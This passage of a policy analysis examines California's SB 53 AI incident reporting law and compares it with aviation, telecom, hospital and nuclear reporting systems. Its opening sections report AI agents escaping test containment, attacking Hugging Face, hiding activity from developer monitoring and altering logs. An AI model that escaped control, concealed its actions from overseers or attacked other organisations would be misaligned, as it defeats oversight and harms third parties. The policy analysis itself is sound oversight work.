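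The law's exclusion is narrower than KQED reports. KQED says it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but it applies to deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The models had instructions to hack, but none to leave the test environment or falsify records. Cal OES could read the exclusion as covering anything that happens during a safety test, but that reading would go well beyond the wording.

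Cal OES has a better argument on the last condition, that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Stealing test answers is far less serious than killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property. But agents that can hide their activity from their developer while attacking another company might do the same to a hospital or a power network. The act doesn't define how large an increase in risk is material, or what to compare it with. It isn't clear from Snow's quoted remark which condition he thought the hack failed to meet.

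He also spoke before METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, published their investigation in late August. If OpenAI had filed a report in the meantime, the act would not have required it to add anything it learned from the investigation.

The public first heard about the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI said days later that its models were responsible, and it gave the two research groups limited access to investigate. The groups could examine 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards and response had worked.

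These voluntary disclosures gave the public far more detail than an anonymized annual report would have. If the incident had qualified, it might have added one to a total published the following January. But mandatory reporting does not depend on the victim noticing an attack and choosing to announce it. Some victims will keep quiet to protect their reputations. From a total that included their cases, legislators would learn something they could not learn from the news.

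### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI

When KQED covered the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed a model escaping containment. By September, Meta had too. Anthropic's and Meta's models had gained unauthorized access to live systems at outside organizations. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, had started from internal environments that were supposed to be secure.

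Pho writes in Mission Local that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. That is reasonable for the three categories based on harm, since nobody has reported injuries or catastrophic damage. An incident counts as deception only if the model deceived its own developer, so deceiving a victim by using a stolen password is not enough. Finding an open connection to the internet would not qualify either, but disguising traffic to get past the developer's monitoring might.

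In an Anthropic test in April, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did this, then went beyond the challenge by building a way to reach the wider internet. The exclusion clearly covers the escape that the researcher asked for. It is less clear whether it covers the extra steps, which happened during the test but without the researcher trying to elicit them. Even without the exclusion, the incident would count only if the model had deceived Anthropic, and escaping is not always deceptive.

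The visa applications that an Anthropic model filed on a live government website are easier to classify. The model seems to have made a mistake after the practice form failed to load, which would not be deception. OpenAI paused another unreleased model in July after the model left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. That incident would also need evidence of deception and of increased catastrophic risk.

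Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

Companies may interpret the deception category differently. If one reports every doubtful case and another reports none, the count will partly reflect how cautious their lawyers are. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that no frontier company had met SB 53's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Cal OES could help companies report consistently by publishing guidance, with examples, on how it interprets the deception category.

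### Proposals to widen reporting

OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, publicly called for a stronger SB 53 after the attack. On 18 September, Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and advise him on several changes to the law. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

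One of the changes was to extend the definition of a critical safety incident to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. Another was to place independent verification organizations inside the companies to audit them. This could improve the incident count as well, because auditors might find events that a company had missed or decided not to report.

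The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's summary, its recommendation on this subject is to "expand safety incident reporting". The summary does not specify which incidents to add or propose any change to what the state publishes about them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

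The Legislature will have to make the change itself. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology recommends updates every year to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

If legislators deleted the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the loss-of-control category, it would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face. It might also cover a coding agent that ignored an instruction and deleted the wrong folder. Legislators could add a new test of seriousness, such as unauthorized access to another organization's systems, or keep the broader wording and let Cal OES sort the trivial cases from the important ones.

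GovAI goes further in its September policy brief, recommending mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends better ways to trace an attack to the agents responsible, and rules on what data developers must preserve. Both would help with counting incidents, because a victim needs to know whose model attacked it to alert the right developer, and a developer that has deleted its logs may be unable to tell whether its model deceived anyone.

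A wide definition risks flooding the authorities with trivial reports, as Bommasani and colleagues warned. California is roughly following their advice to start with a narrow definition and widen it later. The Governor has referred to dozens of recent incidents, which suggests that even a slightly wider definition could take Cal OES from receiving almost no reports to receiving them regularly.

Cal OES would then need a good system of triage to decide which reports to handle first. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, lists triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The authors expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious, and they want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about the serious ones. One of them, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES.

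If staff review the most serious reports first and do not finish by the end of the year, the annual report will make the typical incident look worse than it was. Cal OES could correct for this by publishing the number of reports still waiting for review.

### Comparing years after the definition changes

A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless it is an urgency measure. Suppose Cal OES reviews three incidents in 2027 under the current definition and 24 in 2028 under a wider one.

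| Report due | Incidents that meet the old definition | Incidents that meet only the new definition | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 3 | Not collected | 3 |
| January 2029 | 4 | 20 | 24 |

The published total is eight times as high, but the number under the old definition rose only from three to four. A legislator who saw only the totals might conclude that AI had become far more dangerous in a year. If the number under the old definition had instead fallen to zero, the larger total would have hidden a real improvement in the most serious category.

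Cal OES can calculate a 2028 figure under the old definition by checking each new report against the previous wording. It cannot calculate a 2027 figure under the new definition, because companies had no duty to report the additional incidents that year. That cell in the table is therefore marked "not collected" instead of zero. To give readers a comparable series, the office would have to keep counting under the old definition for a few years after the change and show clearly where the new definition begins.

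The changeover year needs care because Cal OES counts incidents by the date it reviews them. An incident from December 2027 that the office reviews in February 2028 would fall under the old reporting rules but appear in the same report as incidents under the new ones. Sorting incidents by the date they occurred, which every form must include, would separate the two groups.

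## How aviation publishes individual reports without names

Since 1976, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected confidential reports of mistakes and hazards in American aviation from pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and others. Analysts remove the names from the reports and publish many of them. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and pays for the work.

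### How ASRS began

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, in cloud and turbulence. The crew descended to 1,800 feet too early in the approach, and the aircraft hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), the accident investigators blamed a chart that showed the altitude restrictions poorly, along with confusion over air traffic terminology.

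The investigators also learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach six weeks earlier. The crew had reported it through United's new anonymous reporting programme, and United had warned its other pilots and told the FAA. But nobody had a reliable way to pass the warning to pilots at other airlines.

The FAA announced a confidential reporting programme in May 1975, but it could also fine pilots and suspend their licences. It recognized that this "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to regulate or punish anyone in aviation, to redesign the programme and handle the reports. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* adds that NASA had its own reason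 to agree, because the reports would help its research on how people perform and make mistakes at work.

The FAA and NASA signed an agreement in August 1975, and NASA began operating the system on 15 April 1976. In its first quarter, the system received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. This strong start doesn't prove that pilots would have avoided a programme run by the FAA, because such a programme never had a long trial.

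### From the original report to the public database

A captain can report an engine failure to NASA online or by mailing a paper form. Most reports now come through airlines, though, which have their own forms and forward selected information to NASA. In its *Supporting Statement*, filed with the federal budget office in 2025, NASA expected about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, including 107,100 forwarded by airlines. NASA cannot hide the captain's identity from the employer in those cases, because the airline already has the captain's report.

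According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, staff then stamp each report with the date they received it, and two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They sort the report into a broad category and decide how urgently to handle it. If it describes a hazard that needs fixing, such as a faulty navigation aid, they can send the organization responsible a warning without names.

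NASA records the broad category of every report, but analysts choose only some for full analysis and publication. The share was about 20% when Linda Connell, then director of ASRS, told the nonprofit newsroom InvestigateWest that the system's funding had been flat since 1997. That figure is old, and the share may have changed.

If the first officer reports the same engine failure, analysts combine the two accounts in one record. An analyst may also phone the captain to clear up anything uncertain and ask about causes the captain left out, then add the answers to the record.

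NASA then returns the identity strip, the top part of the form, which has the captain's name, address and the date stamp. The captain keeps it as proof of filing a report, and NASA deletes its own copy. NASA therefore does not need to keep a list of people who have reported.

Analysts remove anything else that could even indirectly reveal who the captain is. They also remove the identities of companies (NASA, 2021). The analysts code the report, recording facts such as the phase of flight and the failed component in standard categories so that people can search for similar cases. After a final check of the coding, the record goes into the public database, and NASA destroys the original report.

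Destroying the original protects the captain if somebody later breaks into NASA's files, but then nobody can ask the captain another question. NASA puts the cost of processing at about $3 million a year, nearly all of it for labour. That comes to roughly $24 a report.

### What a published record contains

NASA's *Multi-Engine Turbojet Aircraft Upsets Incidents* (2024) collects 50 records about jets that moved unexpectedly or took up unusual positions in flight. In one, a captain was climbing through 22,000 feet at night when the crew heard a thud and the aircraft swung to one side. An engine had seized. The crew turned back, and the flight attendants described a brief fireball from the engine. The captain landed safely, but admitted to coming in slightly too fast and too low, and to missing a brake check because there was so much else to do.

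In another record, an airliner approaching Indianapolis started to dive, then pitched up too far and began to climb away without a command from the crew. The captain switched off the autopilot as the aircraft came close to stalling, and flew it by hand.

NASA removed different details from the two records:

| Detail | Engine failure | Unexpected climb |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2024 | July 2023 |
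| Time of day | Between 18:01 and 24:00 | Between 06:01 and 12:00 |
| Airport | "ZZZ" | Indianapolis |
| Aircraft | Boeing 737-700 | A medium-large, low-wing transport with two jet engines |
| Airline | "Air Carrier" | "Air Carrier" |
| Phase of flight | Climb | Initial approach |
| Main problem | Aircraft | Air traffic control equipment, navigation facility or buildings |

The analysts named the aircraft model but not the airport in one record, and the airport but not the model in the other. The records don't include a reason, but the choice makes sense. The main problem at Indianapolis was with ground equipment, so readers need to know the location. An engine can fail anywhere, so the aircraft model is more useful in that record. Publishing both details would make the flight easier to identify.

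Both records include the crew's own account. The engine-failure narrative replaces the runway number with "XX". But the record still gives the captain's experience, including 10,000 hours on that type of aircraft, and a colleague who had heard about the fireball would probably recognize the flight.

Until 1995, ASRS analysts removed the make and model of every aircraft before publishing reports, according to the FAA. Cal OES could also start cautiously and publish more detail once it sees how well its first accounts protect companies.

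NASA says ASRS has never revealed who filed a report, but readers may still have guessed some names. The airline can be even easier to guess. In March 2019, as countries were grounding the Boeing 737 Max after two crashes, journalists searched ASRS for reports about the aircraft. The records did not name the airlines, but CNN's *US pilots complained about the 737 Max in a federal database* (2019) pointed out that only two American airlines flew the Max 8.

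The narratives did help readers avoid a false conclusion. Pilots on at least two flights had described the nose of their 737 Max tilting down soon after they engaged the autopilot. Gulf News' *Pilots have reported issues in US with new Boeing jet* explained that this did not appear to involve the anti-stall system under suspicion after a crash in Indonesia the previous October. Many readers would probably have assumed that it did if they had seen only a count of such incidents.

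### Protection from punishment

The FAA may not use an ASRS report, or information taken from it, to discipline the person who filed it, and it may not ask NASA who that person was. It can still use evidence from other sources. If a controller sees an aircraft at the wrong altitude, for example, the FAA can investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule.

A pilot who has reported the event to NASA then has a further protection. The FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

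- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the necessary qualifications or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in an enforcement case during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

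Pilots use the identity strip to prove that they filed a report. The FAA can still record a violation when it waives the penalty, and a pilot who breaks another rule within five years may not get the waiver again. The FAA offers the waiver because it sees filing a report as a sign of a "constructive attitude" that should help prevent future violations. NASA expects that ASRS would lose a significant amount of safety data without these protections.

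Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and NASA prints a warning on the form not to report them. If somebody reports one anyway, NASA forwards the report to the relevant agencies with the person's identity. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an earlier version of the rules, NASA sent reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA. ASRS therefore deals mainly with mistakes, hazards and near misses, and leaves crashes to investigators who know the names of those involved.

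### Alerts, newsletters and searches

NASA can warn people about a hazard long before it publishes a full record. It sends an Alert Bulletin for urgent hazards and a For Your Information notice for less urgent ones, and discusses some of them in a monthly teleconference with the FAA and others. NASA cannot order repairs, so it relies on recipients to act on its alerts.

Some recipients of NASA's notices reply with plans to fix the problem. In 2023 NASA sent a notice about taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport replied that the area met the required standards but agreed that the markings could be hard to see in bad weather. It said it would repaint and enlarge the X on the pavement and move it closer to the runway so that pilots would not think the area was in use. Another notice that year was about two charts that showed different directions for the same holding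 pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA confirmed the error and expected to correct the charts by 5 October.

ASRS's influence on larger reforms is harder to measure. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says the system had considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from unnecessary conversation and tasks at critical points in a flight. Many people contribute to a rule like this, and it might have been adopted without ASRS. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

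Since 1979 NASA has also published CALLBACK, a monthly newsletter that groups excerpts from reports by theme. In the July 2026 issue, NASA's *Routine Summer Operations* (2026), the pilot of a small aircraft describes a failed take-off from a short runway in New Orleans on a hot morning. The aircraft stopped in the grass about 30 feet beyond the end of the runway. The unnamed pilot lists three mistakes that other pilots can learn from: accepting that runway with a slight tailwind, not checking how much the hot air would reduce the aircraft's performance, and waiting too long to abandon the take-off.

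The June issue, NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026), describes a pilot who had to take off over a pickup truck. An airport employee had let someone drive onto the runway to look for a hubcap. A table could count this as a vehicle on a runway, but readers wouldn't learn why the truck was there.

NASA publishes collections of 50 records on topics such as crew fatigue and near collisions. Anyone can also search the narratives and the analysts' codes through NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, and users have run more than 420,000 searches since 2006. NASA staff will also search the database on request. They can produce a rapid analysis for Congress and federal agencies, usually within two to ten working days.

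### Why the number of reports can mislead

ASRS received 9,881 reports in April 2026 and 10,105 in May, and has collected more than 2.3 million since it began. Airline and air taxi pilots filed about half of the May reports, flight attendants 17% and controllers less than 3%.

The yearly figures can change for reasons that have little to do with safety. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 but 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights. Dividing the number of reports by the number of flights would correct for this.

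Even with a denominator, nobody knows what share of events people report. NASA attaches a warning about this to its data. It receives several thousand reports a year about aircraft at the wrong altitude, but these could be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. One area may appear to have more near collisions than another simply because its pilots know more about ASRS and are more willing to report.

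Suppose that two areas have the same number of flights:

| Area | Near collisions | Share that pilots report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| B | 200 | 20% | 40 |

Area A produces 50% more reports, but Area B has twice as many near collisions. Calculating reports per flight would not help, because both areas have the same number of flights.

The same figures could describe one area in two successive years. If near collisions fell from 200 to 100 while a publicity campaign raised the share reported from 20% to 60%, reports would rise from 40 to 60, and safety would appear to have worsened.

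A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which has a separate reporting programme, received 210 reports in January 2025 but only 146 in June. The foundation suggested that the season or better safety might explain the drop, but cautioned that employees might be reporting less. The aviation news outlet AIN (2025) thought reduced reporting could be the more likely explanation because reporting through other systems, including ASRS, had stayed high.

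The number of reports can at least give a minimum number of events. In NASA's example, 881 reports of aircraft off their planned track would mean that at least 881 such events had happened. This assumes that analysts have combined duplicate reports and that the reports are accurate. NASA may phone people to clarify what they wrote, but it does not investigate whether their reports are true. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures.

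Counts from the public database are also distorted because analysts choose which reports to publish. If they published every report of an unusual engine failure but only one in ten reports of a common mistake, a researcher counting the records would greatly overestimate how often the failure happened relative to the mistake.

The FAA therefore generally advises against using ASRS data to determine trends or the distribution of incidents, but says the data can be very effective for identifying hazards. In 2025, some commenters on the system asked NASA to identify and publicize more trends. NASA could tell them when a new kind of problem had appeared, but the reports alone could rarely show whether a familiar one was getting worse.

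### How California's system differs

SB 53 requires developers to report incidents, whereas reporting to ASRS is voluntary. The legal duty should raise the share of incidents that reach Cal OES, but nobody will know exactly what that share is, so the annual total will still be closer to a minimum than to a measurement of how often incidents happen.

ASRS reports also come from individuals, and most readers can learn from a pilot's account without knowing the airline. Under SB 53, the company that files the report is usually the one whose conduct the public wants to judge, so Cal OES cannot protect the source without hiding that company. Managers and lawyers may check a company's report before it is filed, so it is less likely to be as frank as the New Orleans pilot's list of mistakes.

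Employee disclosures to the Attorney General are closer to ASRS in this respect. But the Attorney General also enforces SB 53, and the FAA gave up having reports go to the enforcer when it turned to NASA. This may matter less in California, because an employee will usually be reporting the company's conduct, not their own, and so has more to fear from the company than from the Attorney General.

Cal OES cannot sue for penalties, so it is more like NASA. But NASA is not allowed to tell the FAA who filed a report, whereas Cal OES may share named reports within the state government. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the FAA's waiver for companies that report promptly. Cal OES should keep the original reports, which NASA destroys, because AI incidents are rare and investigators may need an old report when a similar failure happens at another company.

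ASRS deals largely with near misses, which SB 53 covers only in its deception category, so de-identified accounts would probably be most useful in that category. A catastrophic accident would attract so much news coverage that removing the company's name would achieve little.

NASA publishes both narratives and totals throughout the year. Cal OES has to publish only once a year, and can include individual accounts only if it adopts the looser reading of "anonymized and aggregated". SB 53 does not list other developers among those who may receive individual reports. A company with the same kind of log filter as Larkspur might therefore wait more than nine months for a warning, from late March 2026 to January 2027, and then see only a number in the report. The TWA crash happened six weeks after United's near miss. Cal OES could shorten the wait by sending developers de-identified alerts during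 the year, which SB 53 does not explicitly prohibit.

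## How industries pool reports from competing companies

ASRS mainly protects individuals, but other reporting systems protect companies. Airlines, telecommunications companies, hospitals and nuclear plants give outside bodies sensitive information about their failures. These systems differ widely in who may see the results.

### Flight data from competing airlines

In 2007 the FAA and the aviation industry set up Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), in which airlines pool data about their flights. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that manages a research centre for the FAA, runs the system. According to MITRE, four airlines agreed to share data at the start, and the number later grew to 46, covering more than 99% of American airline operations.

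Airlines contribute two main kinds of confidential data: digital data they routinely collect from aircraft recorders on ordinary flights, and written reports that employees submit to their airline about mistakes or hazards. By January 2013, ASIAS had more than 136,000 staff reports and recorder data from over 9 million flights, according to *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

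MITRE combines these data with radar tracks, weather records and air traffic procedures. Suppose a pilot reports coming in to land too fast. The flight recorder shows how fast, and the radar track may show that a late change of route left the crew little time to slow down. If the same thing happens to several airlines at one airport, the procedure there probably needs to change, though a single airline with only its own data might have blamed its pilots.

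Airlines remove the names of the crew and the company before sending data to ASIAS, whereas in ASRS, NASA receives the names and removes them itself. However, MITRE lets each airline view its own ASIAS data in a password-protected portal, so it must be able to tell which data belong to which airline. ASIAS data are therefore anonymous to other participants but probably not to MITRE. This is useful because an analyst needs to know whether ten similar events came from ten airlines or one.

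MITRE is a trusted intermediary that doesn't compete with the airlines and can't fine them. Each participant signs an agreement with MITRE on how it will collect, store, use and share the data. The airline keeps ownership of what it submits, and no other participant can access it directly, according to ASIAS's *About* page. MITRE works for the FAA, so the airlines have to rely on these agreements to keep their data from the regulator.

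Airlines also have a say in how MITRE uses the data. At the time of the 2013 audit, an executive board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labour organizations approved every analysis. The United States Aerospace Safety Team is now responsible for safeguarding participants' trust. Shared control reassures airlines that nobody will search their data for rule violations, but it also lets the industry influence which questions analysts ask. Cal OES could consult developers about categories and definitions without giving them a veto over what it publishes.

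### Benchmarks and legal protection

Airlines get benchmarks in return for their data. A benchmark is a figure for the industry, or for a group of similar airlines, that each airline can compare with its own. If an airline has three unstable landing approaches per thousand flights and similar airlines average two, its managers know to look for a cause, but they don't learn which competitor did best.

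ASIAS can calculate these rates because recorders capture uneventful flights as well as dangerous ones. ASRS has no such denominator, and neither does SB 53, under which developers report only failures. An AI equivalent would need developers to pool routine data, such as the total hours their coding agents ran and the number of times monitoring software caught an agent changing a log.

The accuracy of the rates depends on how complete the data is. In 2013, only 24 of the 44 member airlines supplied recorder data, which covered about 41% of operations by large scheduled airlines. One airline captured only 60% to 75% of its monthly data because it had too few maintenance staff to download the rest. Airlines also sorted staff reports into inconsistent categories, so MITRE translated the categories into a common set and used software to classify the reports again. It treated the reports only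 as indicators of possible risk, since people choose what to report.

ASIAS's principles allow participants to use the information only to find, monitor and reduce safety problems across the aviation system, and rule out using it for punishment. Since 2012 a federal statute has also exempted voluntary airline safety reports, recorder data and ASIAS studies based on them from public records requests to the FAA. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA issued another order in October 2026 to protect certain safety information that industry groups share voluntarily. Unlike ASIAS's principles, SB 53 doesn't restrict the use of incident reports to safety improvement.

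### What ASIAS has achieved, and who cannot see it

One early study began with false or overly cautious terrain warnings in Northern California. These warnings alert pilots that they may be about to hit the ground, and a crew that hears too many false ones could start to ignore them. Analysts used the findings to identify other places in the country with frequent warnings, and the FAA then developed a measure to reduce them.

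From 2007 to 2013, a joint government and industry team identified 76 safety improvements, only five of which resulted from confidential ASIAS data. Some other benefits, such as an airline changing its training after looking at a benchmark, would not show up in this count.

The FAA's inspectors could not see the confidential data or the national trends drawn from them. Only about 70 FAA accounts had access. The auditors surveyed inspectors and analysts, and 216 of the 292 who knew about ASIAS said seeing national trends would improve their oversight of airlines. FAA officials replied that airlines had never intended the data for surveillance.

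Aggregate trends would have been a reasonable compromise, because an inspector could learn that a type of aircraft had a recurring problem without learning which airline had reported it. The FAA had promised to develop a way to give field inspectors these trends by 2010, then moved the deadline to December 2015. A follow-up by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still did not have them, and that the FAA had no robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis.

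The public sees even less of the evidence, though it can benefit from the safer procedures that result. In 2013, the results of ASIAS studies went into reports with limited distribution and were presented at closed meetings of more than 500 safety professionals, where the FAA did not hand out copies of the slides.

Pooling data doesn't ensure that anybody will spot a danger in time. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. ASIAS gave investigators conflicting initial and later estimates of how often aircraft had come close to each other near the airport (Price, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). Price's group at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had to document what warning signs existed, who could see them and how people had used them before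 the crash. The NTSB later recommended reforms that included data sharing (NTSB, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*).

### The four-company rule for telecommunications outages

American telecommunications companies report major outages to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). During disasters they can also report which equipment is working and how many customers have lost service. The FCC treats both kinds of report as confidential by default, but publishes aggregated, anonymized information about the state of communications in a disaster area.

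In 2021 the FCC decided to give state, federal, Tribal and territorial agencies direct access to the reports if they had a "need to know". It needed a rule for what those agencies could tell the public. Under the regulation in the eCFR, the federal government's online rulebook, an agency may publish information from the reports only if it meets two conditions:

- The information combines data from at least four service providers.
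- Nobody can identify any of those providers, either by name or "in substance".

The rule counts companies, not reports, so twenty outages at three companies are still too few. Including enough companies isn't sufficient if the published figures still identify one of them. Suppose a storm cuts off customers of three mobile companies and the only cable company in a county. An agency could publish the total number of customers without service. If it added that 9,000 of them used cable, people in the county would know which company it meant.

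The FCC (2020) had already proposed four. This number applies to the agencies that receive access, and the FCC did not write it as a general limit on its own publications.

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum number of companies for publishing aggregate data. If Cal OES adopted the FCC's rule and only three developers reported incidents, it could not publish even a statewide total. But the act requires an annual report, so Cal OES would need an exception for basic totals, though it could still apply the rule to more detailed tables. Whether four companies are enough to prevent re-identification depends on what else readers know.

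### Europe's annual report on telecommunications incidents

*Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (2025), a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides "anonymised and aggregated information" about major incidents at telecommunications companies. This is close to what SB 53 requires.

Telecom companies report incidents to their national authorities. At the start of each year, the authorities send summaries to ENISA, which combines them. The report on 2021 covered 168 incidents from 26 EU countries and two others (Paganini, 2022, *ENISA provides data related to major telecom security incidents in 2021*). National authorities know which company reported each incident and can question it, while readers of the European report see only the combined results.

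The report on 2024 has much more in it than a total:

| What a reader may want to know | What ENISA reports |
|---|---|
| Why did the incidents happen? | Broad root causes, then detailed technical causes |
| How much disruption did each cause produce? | User hours lost |
| What stopped working? | Affected services and technical equipment |
| Is the problem changing? | Trends over several years in causes, services, severity, incidents and user hours lost |

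User hours lost are the number of affected users multiplied by the length of the outage in hours. An outage that affects 10,000 people for three hours counts as 30,000 user hours. With this measure, a brief local fault counts for less than a national failure, and readers can see when a rare cause does a lot of damage.

ENISA can show, without naming any company, that system failures have been the most common cause of incidents for years. Malicious acts have stayed fairly stable and have had little impact. Mobile telephone and internet services have been the most affected for eight years in a row. These findings might surprise a legislator who had followed only the news about hackers, and might lead them to put more effort into preventing ordinary technical failures.

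Readers can follow the trends only if the categories stay the same. ENISA's *Telecom Security Incidents 2022* (2024) also covered root causes, services, equipment, severity and user hours, so readers can compare the two editions. It covered hardware failures, software bugs and faulty software updates separately.

The totals can still mislead when several reports cover the same incident. User hours lost in 2021 were about six times the previous year's figure, largely because three countries separately reported the same large incident. California could have a similar problem if a developer and the company its model attacked both filed reports and Cal OES counted them as two incidents.

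ENISA also takes months to publish its reports. Its report on 2022 came out in March 2024, and its report on 2024 came out in July 2025. Cal OES has to report on 1 January, immediately after the year ends, so it will have much less time to analyse the last reports it receives that year.

### How patient safety organizations remove identities

An American hospital can send reports of errors and near misses to a patient safety organization (PSO), which collects reports from many hospitals and advises on how to prevent such errors. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 generally keeps this material, including the hospital's frank discussion of an error, out of lawsuits. The law doesn't protect ordinary medical records or the underlying facts, so a patient can still find out what happened and sue.

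The PSO knows which hospital sent a report, so it can tell that hospital how it compares with others. The PSO may also contribute data to a national network of patient safety databases run by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. A separate privacy centre removes identifying information before the data enter the network. The agency then publishes national totals and charts.

Federal rules set a standard for when information no longer identifies a hospital, doctor or other provider, or the person who made the report. There are two ways to meet it.

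The first is for a statistical expert to determine that the risk of the expected recipient identifying the provider or reporter is very small. The expert must consider what the recipient could learn by combining the data with other reasonably available information, and must document the method and results.

The second is to remove a list of identifiers, such as names, street addresses, telephone numbers and licence numbers, including those of related organizations and people such as parent companies and employers. Whoever releases the information must also have no actual knowledge that the recipient could still work out the identity. Health privacy law protects patients' identities separately.

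No standard list would mention Larkspur's unusual log filter. But an editor using the second method would still have to remove it from the report if they knew that the company's engineers had given public talks about it. An expert using the first method would have to search for such talks before deciding whether to leave the filter in.

SB 53 has no comparable test, but Cal OES could adopt one and explain in each annual report how it applied the test. The expert method suits frontier AI better because it covers identifying technical details as well as names.

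The agency did not release the national network's first data until 2019, 14 years after Congress passed the act. Hospitals and PSOs had recorded events in different ways, which made the reports hard to combine. Cal OES can avoid this problem with a standard form, since developers report to it directly.

### Candour among nuclear plants

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) lets its members see plants' identities. American utilities founded it in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open in that accident, much as one had at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not received an adequate warning.

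The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) collects reports of events at nuclear plants and shares the lessons with other plants. It also inspects and grades each plant, using teams that include experts on loan from other utilities, and shares the results privately with the utilities' chief executives. A poor grade can embarrass an executive in front of colleagues and raise the plant's insurance costs. An anonymous industry average would put much less pressure on executives.

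The public does not see the inspection reports or grades. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could withhold INPO event reports from a group that had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The court gave strong protection to commercial information that a company supplies voluntarily and would not normally publish. AI developers can't rely on the same reasoning for reports that a law requires them to file.

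Private criticism does not always work. In 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had already criticized the plant's management in private, but its criticism was more effective after the commission had acted in public. INPO sent the utility a harsh assessment after the shutdown, and the chief executive left soon afterwards.

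INPO suits an industry in which a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against every plant. Many utilities also had little direct competition when they founded INPO. AI developers share a similar interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but they compete for the same customers, so they have more reason to keep technical details from each other.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, runs the closest equivalent in frontier AI. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all six signed an agreement to share safety information voluntarily.

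The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026):

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards.
- Threats, such as information about people trying to gain unauthorized access to a model.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action by models.

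Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing models. The forum has legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Its brief does not describe any step to hide the contributing company from other members. With six companies, hiding it would often be difficult because a jailbreak may work only on a particular model.

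Larkspur could probably share its altered filter through an agreement like this, since the incident concerns a model acting autonomously. Other developers could then check their own logs within days. They would get far more detail than California's annual report provides, but the public and legislators would get nothing.

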